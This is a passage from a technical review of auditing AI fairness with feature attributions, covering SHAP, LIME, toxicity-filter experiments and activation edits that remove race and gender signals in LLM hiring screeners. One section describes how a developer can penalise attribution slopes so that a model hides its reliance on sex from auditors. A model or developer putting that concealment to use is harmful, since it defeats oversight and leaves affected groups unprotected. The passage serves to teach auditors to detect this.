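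An attribution can also assign a gap to a feature whose data are correct. In another simulation, the training data missed some of women's defaults. This had no visible effect until the model received a shopping score that was correlated with sex. The model then used the score to reproduce the error, and the resulting gap was attributed to shopping, although the simulation had recorded shopping correctly. Adding sex as an input shifted this part of the gap to sex, while the part caused by a separate error in job histories stayed with job history. An auditor might therefore build a diagnostic model that includes the protected attribute, even if the office would never use it for decisions. However, adding sex isolated the error in the simulation only because men and women had equal true default rates by design. If the rates had differed, the gap attributed to sex would have included the real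 difference as well.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) splits the gap between men and women in a model of US census incomes in a similar way, using a majority vote among five related rules for dividing credit. Under most of the rules, age and weekly working hours counted against women, and marital status counted against men. The paper also notes that the pattern within each group affects the choice of remedy. If a feature raises both groups' chances of a good outcome but raises men's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making everyone worse off. If it helps men and hurts women, reducing its influence raises women's chances. Neither calculation can show whether shorter working hours are a fair reason for a lower prediction.

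### Whether the model "uses" ethnicity

To compute v(S), SHAP has to fill in the features outside S, commonly in one of two ways. The marginal version draws the missing values from all claimants, whatever the known features are, while the conditional version draws them only from claimants who share the known features. If the only known feature is that a claimant belongs to group A, the marginal version gives an expected score of 1.65, the average, and the conditional version gives 2.2, group A's average.

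The effect is easiest to see in an extreme case. Say everyone in group A has exactly two address changes and four months of irregular income, and everyone in group B has exactly one and two. Any single feature now reveals the other two. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first moves a group A claimant's expected score from 1.65 to 2.2, and the others add nothing. Each of the three comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. The gap of 1.1 then divides as follows, with rounding:

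| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Conditional, ethnicity left off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Months of irregular income | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Ethnicity | 0 | 0.37 | – |

One standard method attributes no part of the scores to ethnicity, while another, applied to the same formula and people, attributes a third of the gap in scores to it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is right. In their simplest example, a program returns its first input and ignores the second, which always equals the first. The conditional version divides the credit equally between the two inputs. Janzing and colleagues object that an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone sets an input by hand, and that setting one input does not change the others.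 Kumar and colleagues, however, cite researchers who want attributions to count indirect influence, because it can expose a proxy such as the neighbourhoods that lenders once used to exclude Black borrowers.

Kumar and colleagues find serious faults in both versions. The marginal version has to run the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and its outputs for these may mean little. The conditional version needs a second model of how all the features are related, and its results depend on which features the auditor lists. That is why the last two columns of the table differ. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that marginal values are much simpler to estimate.

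*Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Much of this dispute comes from different meanings of the word "uses". The marginal version shows whether the score depends on the entry in the ethnicity field. The conditional version shows whether knowing a claimant's ethnicity helps to predict her score, which the office could learn more easily by comparing the groups' average scores. If an audit report gives an attribution for ethnicity without naming the version, readers cannot tell which of these it shows.

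### Why ignoring ethnicity does not make a model fair

Computer scientists call leaving out protected attributes "fairness through unawareness". The formula does this and still produces the gap, because both of its inputs are proxies. A zero attribution for ethnicity therefore doesn't guarantee equal average scores. It isn't required for them either. If the office subtracted 1.1 points from every claim in group A, the groups would have equal averages even though ethnicity would have the largest attribution.

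Whether that adjustment would be fair again depends on where the points came from. It would correct the scores if the register had counted moves twice, but hide real errors if group A had made more of them. Deck and colleagues cite Binns's argument that ignoring protected attributes makes moral sense only if differences between groups come from personal choices, not structural injustice.

In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove that a zero attribution for the protected attribute guarantees identical score distributions in both groups when the model is a weighted sum and all its features are independent. But features are rarely independent in a city where ethnic groups differ in housing and work.

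The test still fails with conditional values. Mougan and colleagues construct a case in which two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are more spread out. The conditional attribution to group membership is zero for everyone, yet a high enough threshold would flag people from only one group.

They propose comparing the attributions of all the other features instead. Suppose group A averaged four address changes and one month of irregular income, and group B averaged one and six. Both groups would average 2.3 points, so comparing average scores would show no difference. But address changes would add 1.5 points more in group A, and irregular income would add 1.5 points more in group B. To test for such differences, they train a second model to guess each person's group from that person's attributions. If it guesses better than chance, they conclude that the first model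 treats the groups unequally.

The test finds differences that cancel out in the totals but still matter to individuals. A member of group A who has moved often but has a steady income does not benefit from the low scores of others in her group. However, the test is a very strict definition of unequal treatment, because a model fails if any feature it relies on is distributed differently in the two groups, even if everyone agrees that the feature is relevant. A failed test is therefore better evidence of where to investigate than of wrongdoing.

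Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument Deck and colleagues summarise, are among those who raise a deeper objection to the counterfactual test. They doubt that one can change a person's sex or race and hold all else fixed. If insecure housing and irregular work are part of what it means to belong to group A in this city, changing only the ethnicity field in a file does not produce a description of an otherwise identical member of group B.

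Janzing and colleagues help answer this objection by distinguishing a person's features from the numbers entered into the program. An auditor can change an entry, and if the score moves, the program responds to that entry, which is enough to detect direct bias. The objection is strongest against concluding from an unchanged score that ethnicity made no difference to how the office treated the claimant.

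### Predicting what would change the score

People also use attributions to predict how the model's output would change if an input were different. A claimant may want to know whether a more regular income would lower her score, and an auditor may want to know whether the model responds to a suspected proxy.

Suppose a neural network scores claims using only the number of months with irregular income. The average score is 0.30 and a claimant with eight such months scores 0.50, so her eight months get an attribution of 0.20. Two networks could both produce these numbers, yet a ninth month could raise her score to 0.55 in one and lower it to 0.45 in the other, perhaps because people with irregular income nearly all year have learned to report it properly. She therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether another month would raise or lower her score.

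Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem extends to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, adds up a model's slopes on the way from a reference case to the actual one.

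A rule might use the attribution to guess which of two ways a model behaves near the claimant's data, such as rising or falling. For any such rule, the worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. This is because completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, and so to the model's behaviour on cases far from the claimant's. A flexible model can behave in almost any way on those distant cases without changing its behaviour near hers.

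The proof assumes a model about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, so it doesn't cover the office's formula. Anyone who knows the averages can recover the formula's weight of 0.5 by dividing the claimant's 0.75 points for moving by 1.5, her distance from the average. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for one family of simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

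A worst-case theorem leaves open whether networks trained on real data behave this way. The paper therefore also reports experiments with ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. The experiments used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

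Their alternative is to run the model many times with slightly different inputs. If the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features with no false alarms and catch more than 90% of the cases in which the model responds. The office can do this only if the developer lets it run the model freely.

For audits, the theorems matter more for proxies than for the protected attribute itself. They assume features that take more than a few values, such as income or age, so they do not cover a protected attribute recorded as yes or no. An auditor can see what that entry does by switching it and running the model once more on each claim. Proxies also tend to come in correlated groups, such as postcode, rent and type of housing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated,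 and proposes attributions to whole groups instead.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

LIME explains a model's prediction for a single case by fitting a simple model that imitates the original near that case. Fidelity is how well the simple model imitates the original. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race, using data on incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

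For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below its average. For a network that predicted incomes, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The differences were 2.4 points or less on the other two datasets, and they were also small when the model being explained was a simple regression. SHAP showed no differences when it used all the features, but some appeared when the researchers limited it to a few, which makes explanations easier to read. The smallest group did not always get the worst explanations.

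These errors can distort an audit. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap between groups in the imitation differs from the gap in the real model by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. If the city's model flags 20% of group A and 15% of group B, but the imitation flags 17% and 15%, an auditor who studies the imitation will see a gap of two percentage points instead of five. Retraining LIME to concentrate on the cases it got wrong narrowed the differences in fidelity on three of the four datasets but did not remove them. Developers can also make explanations look fair when the model is not, so an auditor with access to the outcomes should check those too.

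### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Because explanations are unreliable, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants institutions to use interpretable models for important decisions. Deck and colleagues report her view that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are fundamentally unfaithful to it and do not reveal how it reaches its decisions. An explanation that differs at all from the model it describes is wrong about some cases, and an office that relies on it cannot know which. Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features in a table, as welfare files largely do.

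Her argument is strong on faithfulness. The office can read the weights in its formula directly, without SHAP, so methods cannot disagree about them. But although the formula is as readable as a model can be, reading it does not reveal the gap of 1.1 points. The office needs the group averages to find the gap, and then has to decide whether it is acceptable. Amsterdam chose an interpretable model to detect welfare fraud and still found bias in it. The charge of unfaithfulness also does not apply to repeated runs of an opaque model, since they show how the model itself behaves, not how an imitation does.

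Another reply is that simplicity can itself be unfair. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) calls a rule simple if it sorts people by some of their features, ignores the rest and gives everyone in the same category that category's average score. Short decision trees and rules with few variables work this way. The paper assumes that one group is disadvantaged, meaning that fewer of its members have the features that lead to high scores, but that group membership makes no difference to the score once all the features are known.

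Their main example is a college that stops reading application essays. Say it has 20 places and 100 applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. Twenty-five advantaged and ten disadvantaged applicants have written strong essays, and nothing else distinguishes the applicants. Without the essays, the college can only choose at random. On average, it admits seven strong writers and ten disadvantaged applicants.

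If it first admitted the ten strong writers from the disadvantaged group and filled the other places at random, it would admit about 13 strong writers and 14 disadvantaged applicants, doing better on both counts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule, some more complex rule is at least as good on both counts for any number of places, and strictly better for at least one.

They also prove that simplicity creates a reason to discriminate. Half of the advantaged applicants write well but only a fifth of the disadvantaged ones do, so a college that cannot see the essays can admit more strong writers by favouring the advantaged group. If it read the essays, it would gain nothing by knowing the group. The authors see a parallel in a field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, and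 one leading interpretation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records used race to guess who had one.

The first theorem shows only that some complex rule is better, not that complex rules are better in general. If the college read every essay and chose among the strong writers at random, it would admit 20 strong writers but only about six disadvantaged applicants, fewer than a lottery would. The improved rule works because it uses group membership, which discrimination law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that colleges can lawfully consider many real categories of disadvantage, such as region or type of school.

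Their definition is also compatible with Rudin's position, because a model can be readable without grouping people so coarsely. The office could add a line to its points table that removes the points for a missing payslip if the employer never issues payslips. The table would be longer and fairer, and an official could still add up a score by hand.

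## Experiments that use attributions to find and reduce bias in hate speech filters

A points table can work for welfare files but not for online comments, where the same word may be an insult in one sentence and harmless in the next. Many platforms therefore filter hate speech with neural networks. A well-known fault is that a network may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of hate if most of the training comments that contain it are hateful. It may then flag harmless comments by or about gay people. Feature attributions seem well suited to catching this, because they score each word by how much it contributed to the network's decision.

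Wang and colleagues tested this idea in a large quantitative study. They found that attributions can be used to flag biased predictions, but not to pick the fairest of several models. Attributions also helped to train a fairer model, though this finding needs qualifying.

### How the study measured reliance and unfairness

The researchers used Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two public collections of online comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic. They kept comments that mention one of the groups they were comparing: Black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. They dropped comments with slurs, reasoning that a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

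Two of the filters were BERT and RoBERTa, older networks that learn to classify text from labelled examples. The other three were small language models, one Llama and two Qwen, which were asked whether each comment was toxic. The researchers also made several versions of each filter using standard methods for reducing bias, such as rebalancing the training data or telling a language model not to rely on stereotypes.

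They compared 16 variants of attribution, including a version of SHAP. Occlusion hides a word and measures how much the output changes. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and gradient methods measure how steeply the output would change if each number changed slightly. Researchers can either average the resulting slopes or combine them into a single length (the L2 norm). Positive and negative slopes cancel out in an average, while the length keeps their overall size but does not show whether the word pushed the verdict towards "toxic" or away from it. Attention methods use the weights that a network gives to each word while it processes the others.

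The study computed two numbers for each comment. *Reliance on identity words* is the attribution score furthest from zero among the comment's identity words. If "Muslim" gets 0.30 and "Islamic" gets −0.10, the reliance is 0.30. *Individual unfairness* is how many percentage points the filter's confidence in its original classification changes when the researchers replace the identity words with those of the other groups.

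### Flagging biased predictions

If attributions reveal bias, comments with high reliance should also have high unfairness. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the two go together by their correlation, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if the match is perfect. They calculated it separately for each group and verdict and averaged the sizes. These are some of the results for race on Civil Comments:

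| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and gradient lengths did best on Qwen3-4B. Averaged gradients were almost useless, although they are computed from the same gradients as the lengths. The best methods also did well on the other filters and in a small test on tweet sentiment.

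The researchers then ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by gradient length and split them in half. Average unfairness was 5.02 points in the upper half, which the method flagged, and 0.09 in the lower half, so the flagged half contained about 98% of the measured unfairness.

This is better than would be expected from a correlation of 0.32, possibly because the split pools all groups and both verdicts. When a filter's probability is close to 0 or 1, changing any one word hardly moves it, so the slopes and the measured unfairness are both small. Gradient lengths may therefore partly reflect how uncertain a verdict is, rather than how much the filter relies on identity words. The ranking would still be useful, because uncertain verdicts are the most likely to flip when the group changes.

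Asking a language model about bias worked much less well. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced its previous answer, it answered yes for only 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and those had lower average unfairness (0.07) than the rest (2.59). GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better. It flagged 399 of the same predictions, and those had higher average unfairness (4.42) than the rest (2.35).

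More faithful attributions were not better at detecting bias. To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues hid the words that each method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. On BERT, a method called DecompX did best on this test, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Attention scored much lower for faithfulness but had a correlation of 0.62. The researchers suggest that this is because faithfulness depends on all the words in a comment, while their bias measure concerns only the identity words, and because hiding a word is not the same as replacing it with the name of another group. An auditor looking for bias therefore cannot choose a method by its general faithfulness.

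In a small study, six annotators looked at attributions for 48 comments and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and measured unfairness was 0.43 when they saw occlusion scores without direction and 0.34 when the scores included direction. It was only 0.12 for the method they found easiest to interpret. Nobody rated the predictions without attributions, so the study cannot show that attributions improved anyone's judgment.

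### Choosing the fairest model

Wang and colleagues tested whether a company that has trained several filters could find the fairest by comparing how much they rely on identity words. They used seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa and four of each language model. They measured each version's average reliance on a validation set, a few hundred comments set aside for such choices, and checked whether it predicted the version's unfairness on other comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness itself on the validation set, which ranked the language model versions perfectly.

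Attributions can show which of a model's predictions are less fair and still fail to show which of two models is less fair, because methods for reducing bias also change a model's behavior and therefore its attributions. Suppose two comments have reliance scores of 0.2 and 0.4 in filter A, and unfairness of 1 and 2 points. In filter B, the same comments have reliance scores of 0.1 and 0.2, but unfairness of 3 and 6 points. Within each filter, the comment with the higher score has the less fair prediction. But filter B is three times as unfair as filter A on average, even though its average reliance is half as high.

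The researchers did no better than chance at ranking models by their gaps between groups in accuracy, false alarms or missed toxic comments, whether they used attributions or direct measurements on the validation set. A few hundred comments may be too few to estimate such gaps.

These results also raise a doubt about using attributions to flag single predictions. An auditor who has a list of identity words and can run the filter could swap those words instead. On Qwen3-4B, gradients took 0.24 seconds per comment and occlusion took 4.2 seconds, whereas a swap between two groups needs only one more ordinary run of the model. Attributions have a clearer advantage when a swap would produce nonsense, as it would in a comment about Black History Month.

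### Penalising reliance during training

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Wang and colleagues added a second term:

total loss = task loss + α × average reliance on identity words

The weight α sets how strongly training discourages reliance. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the filter may lose accuracy. The researchers tried several values and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and a chosen fairness measure on the validation set.

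Across attribution methods, the penalty consistently narrowed the gap between groups in missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. It often reduced other disparities too, but not always. The table shows the results for racial bias in BERT when the penalty used Integrated Gradients. Each row is a separate filter tuned for that row's measure. The original filter's accuracy was 79.0%.

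| Measure | Before (points) | After (points) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in missed toxic comments | 8.9 | 2.1 | 78.0% |
| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 | 78.4% |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 | 78.6% |
| Gap in false alarms | 1.0 | 3.3 | 78.6% |

Even the filter tuned to narrow the gap in false alarms had a gap three times as large. A platform that mainly wanted to avoid removing harmless comments would have done better without this version of the penalty.

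The conflict is sharper with counterfactual data augmentation, an older method that adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. It cut BERT's individual unfairness on race from 3.2 to 0.5 points but raised the gap between groups in false alarms from 0.5 to 5.9 and in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5. Individual unfairness can fall while these gaps grow because comments about the two groups differ in more than their identity words. In preliminary experiments, combining the older methods with the penalty sometimes brought individual unfairness close to zero, but the researchers do not report how this affected the gaps between groups.

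### Reducing bias or hiding it

In 2020, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues used a very similar penalty in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* to show how a developer could deceive an auditor. They took networks that predicted outcomes such as income, credit risk and reoffending, and trained them further with a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to a sensitive feature such as sex. Before the extra training, SHAP ranked sex among the five most important features for about 3,800 people in the income data. Afterwards it did so for almost nobody, and five other attribution methods showed a similar drop. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Some gaps between groups grew and others shrank, with no clear pattern.

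The networks still used the sensitive feature, since they were more accurate than networks that received the same value of it for everyone. The penalty makes the output flat around the values that occur in the data, such as 0 for men and 1 for women, but the output can still rise between them. Switching the feature from 0 to 1 would reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the slope at either value.

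Wang and colleagues are more hopeful about such penalties and give two reasons for the disagreement. They tuned the strength of the penalty for both fairness and accuracy, whereas they say the earlier researchers tuned it for accuracy alone. They also checked whether attributions still rose and fell with unfairness, while Dimanov and colleagues looked only at the size of the attributions. In filters trained with a penalty, occlusion and most gradient lengths still tracked unfairness well, but attention became much less informative, especially when the penalty itself had used attention. An auditor should therefore avoid the attribution method that the developer used in the penalty.

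The two studies conflict more in their conclusions than in their findings. Dimanov and colleagues measured gaps between groups, and Wang and colleagues' results for such gaps are mixed. A developer can use much the same technique to reduce bias or to conceal it. An auditor can't tell which has happened from a low attribution alone, and has to test the filter's behaviour directly.

### What a list of identity words leaves out

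Wang and colleagues had to list the identity words in advance. Their results barely changed when they computed reliance from a handful of pronouns instead of the full list of 222 words per gender, which suggests that an incomplete list may be adequate. But their unfairness measure is also a counterfactual test on listed words, so the study compares two ways of measuring a word's influence and provides little evidence about proxies.

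Dialect is one such proxy. Earlier research cited in the study found that hate speech filters are biased against African American English. If a filter penalised the dialect but ignored the identity words, swapping "Black" for "white" would not change its output, and the measured unfairness would be zero. The data also left out comments in the dialect that mention no group.

In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict crime rates in the 34 wards of Bristol from government data on jobs, school pupils and residents' race and religion. They called a model unfair if its average error differed between wards with a high and a low share of some group. When they removed race and religion from the inputs, one network's gap in error between wards with many and few Chinese residents barely changed, from 13.4 to 13.5 crimes per 1,000 people. Other inputs, such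 as the figures on jobs and pupils, acted as proxies because they indirectly reflected who lived where. Some gaps did shrink, and the one for white residents fell from 2.5 to 0.6.

The researchers also tried four standard methods of reducing bias, none of which uses attributions: duplicating records from the smaller group of wards, blending records into new ones, adding noise to the duplicates and giving the smaller group more weight. They counted a method as effective if it narrowed a gap by more than 25%. Only nine of the 128 combinations of method, model, group and test met that threshold, and several widened the gap. For instance, adding noise raised one network's gap for Chinese residents from 13.2 to 24.4.

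The methods succeeded slightly more often when Bo and colleagues drew the training and test records at random from the same years (six of 64 combinations) than when they trained on 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022 (three of 64). The researchers attribute the difference to changes in the data. Lockdowns cut crime, a new rule changed who could get free school meals, and the figures on race and religion came from a single census.

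This experiment used one city's public data and did not test a system in use. Chinese residents make up 7.6% of the central ward but less than 1% of most wards, so the gap for them may largely reflect how hard it is to predict crime in a city centre. Still, the study identifies a risk that also applies to hate speech filters. Wang and colleagues trained and tested BERT and RoBERTa on comments from the same collections, so they did not test whether a penalised filter would stay fair as people's language changed.

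### Attributions and commercial moderation

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test on deployed filters. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Perspective API, a free service from a Google subsidiary. They compared the services' decisions with human labels, swapped identity words and used SHAP to examine the errors.

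Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" raised the scores of non-hateful texts that the services wrongly flagged as hateful. Of the 50 clusters of words that contributed most to these false alarms in Google's own service, 26 named a group. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts that the services missed. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others.

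The word swaps did not always agree with the other evidence. Google's commercial service raised many false alarms on texts about Muslims, yet swapping the listed words for Muslims did not show a large bias. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" were responsible. If so, the word list missed a proxy for Muslim identity.

SHAP helped explain errors here but not find them, because the researchers applied it only to texts already known from human labels to be misjudged. Even this took more than a million queries. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in a RoBERTa filter, which relied heavily on explicit words and had trouble with indirect toxicity. It recommends using attributions to show such failures to human moderators.

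Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are now turning to large language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions, according to Chance and Chang (2026) in *Policy Over Purpose*. Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on reclaimed slurs, which members of a community may use with pride. No system reliably agreed with the judgments of community members, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. An attribution that points to the slur would not help much, because the word affects the verdict whether the writer is expressing pride or attacking someone. Wang and colleagues removed slurs from their data, so their results do not cover this problem.

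They also left out models that write a chain of thought before they answer. When they tried attributions on such models, the high scores went mainly to the model's own reasoning rather than to the words of the comment.

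## Experiments that locate and remove race and gender inside language models

A filter trained to rely less on a list of identity words can still react to clues that are not on the list, such as dialect. If a language model represents race in its activations regardless of which clue it inferred race from, developers might be able to remove that representation without listing the clues. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried this on models that screen job applicants.

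### How a concept can be a direction

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and, at each of its layers, represents every token as a long list of numbers. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, uses 2,048 numbers per token. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed way of combining these numbers into one score. Texts that involve the concept score higher than texts that don't. Usually no single number in the list represents race or gender.

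To find a direction, researchers run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as the names of the people in them, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. They have found directions for honesty, sentiment and political views this way.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) gives two reasons for caution in interpreting these directions. First, models can represent more concepts than there are numbers in their activations, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and a direction for race may carry other information too. Second, a direction that separates two groups shows only that the model distinguishes them. To learn whether the distinction affects decisions, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

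### How the edit works

Karvonen and Marks took their directions from short invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that a language model had written for an earlier study. Suppose a model used only two numbers per token. At each layer, the method has four steps:

1. *Average the activations for each group.* Say the average is (7, 4) for scenarios with Black-associated names and (1, 0) for those with White-associated names.
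2. *Find the direction u.* The difference is (6, 4). Dividing each number by its usual spread (its standard deviation) stops numbers that always vary a lot from dominating. If the spreads are 2 and 1, the result is (3, 4). Scaling this to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8).
3. *Find the midpoint b.* Each group's score along u, its projection, is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. That makes 7.4 for the Black average and 0.6 for the White average, so b = 4.
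4. *Move every new activation to the midpoint.* The edit replaces each activation v by v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is the projection of v.

Suppose the model reads a resume with a Black-associated name, and v is (8, 4). Its projection is 8, which is 4 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (5.6, 0.8). If the same resume with a White-associated name gives (5, 0), the projection is 3, and the edit adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which also gives (5.6, 0.8). The later layers therefore receive the same input for both candidates.

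The two versions match exactly because they differed only along u. If the second had been (5, 1), it would have ended at (5.12, 1.16), and a small difference would have remained. The edit therefore weakens the signal of race but may not erase it.

Karvonen and Marks do the same for gender and apply both edits to every token at every layer. They chose the midpoint because the simpler method of setting the projection to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example, zero is below both groups' averages, so using it would push activations to values that rarely occur in the model.

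### Fair in simple tests, biased in realistic ones

The main experiment used 111 real resumes from people in information technology. Karvonen and Marks changed the name on each to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

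In the simple version of the test, the average gaps were small. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. The table shows the gap in interview rates, in percentage points, for the four models whose internals they could edit. Positive numbers mean a higher interview rate for Black candidates. The first three columns of results are averages over the four instructions, calculated from the published rates.

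| Model | Simple test | With details about Meta | After the edit | Largest gap under one instruction after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 3.2 |

Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) also favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points once the prompt described Meta. The gaps shrank when models had to write brief reasons before answering, but grew again when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasons never mentioned race or gender. Women generally had a smaller advantage over men than Black candidates had over White ones.

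Deleting the most obvious possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself, made little difference, so the cause remains unclear. An employer could therefore test an anti-bias instruction, find that it works, and then lose its benefit by adding a seemingly harmless paragraph to the prompt.

### What the edit changed

The edit reduced the average gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. These averages look better than the results for single instructions, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Gemma-3 12B, for example, small gaps in favour of Black candidates remained under three instructions, and a gap of 2.7 points in favour of White candidates remained under the fourth. The largest remaining gap under any one instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women. With only 111 resumes, some of these differences may be due to chance.

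The edit also worked when the resumes had no names. Karvonen and Marks added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black institutions by up to 7.6 points on average, and the edit cut every model's average gap to at most just over 2 points. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, but the directions came from scenarios unrelated to them. This is good evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race, and that the edit can remove the effect of a proxy that nobody specified in advance.

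The intervention reduced the models' general ability modestly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Mistral lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 lost 0.5, but Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

The edit can also have the less visible effect of changing how many candidates the model recommends. With the details about Meta, Gemma-3 12B originally recommended interviews for 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates. After the edit, it recommended 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this one, because both groups ended up above the favoured group's original rate. In Mistral, the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%, while the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%. An employer that uses the edit would need to check how much each group's rate has changed, as well as whether the gap has closed.

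### Race subspaces in two small models

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea. They invented applicants to 20 universities and 40 kinds of job, gave them names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White background, and asked Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B whether to accept them. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Since they looked for prompts on which the models were biased, these figures do not show how common such bias is.

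Their main measure, BiasScore, compares decisions about applicants with identical qualifications. A profile scores 0 if the model makes the same decision for all four groups, and 50 if it accepts two groups and rejects the other two. The BiasScore is the average over all profiles.

Instructions to be fair often backfired. In hiring, telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its BiasScore from 8.6 to 20.3, an increase of 137%. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it by 141%. Other instructions brought the score to zero, but only because Gemma rejected everyone. Given the same kinds of instruction, LLaMA often accepted nearly everyone.

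Nguyen and Tan then searched the activations for race. They did not look for a single direction but for a subspace, a set of many directions. A training procedure looked for the part of the activations that, when copied from one applicant to another, changes the decision in the same way as swapping their names. At its best layer, Gemma's subspace predicted the effect of a swap about 85% of the time. To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. The results for Gemma were:

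| Task | BiasScore | Acceptance rates before | Acceptance rates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 to 5.8 (57% lower) | Highest: White, 62%; lowest: Black, 50% | Highest: Black, 63%; lowest: White, 58% |
| Hiring | 8.6 to 5.3 (37% lower) | Highest: White, 70%; lowest: Black, 62% | Highest: Black, 68%; lowest: Asian and White, 66% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates fell from about 12 to 5 percentage points in admissions and from 7.5 to 1.5 in hiring. The hiring gap nearly closed even though the BiasScore fell by only 37%, because many decisions still depended on race but the differences cancelled out across applicants. Karvonen and Marks report only gaps in rates, so the same cancellation could have occurred in their results.

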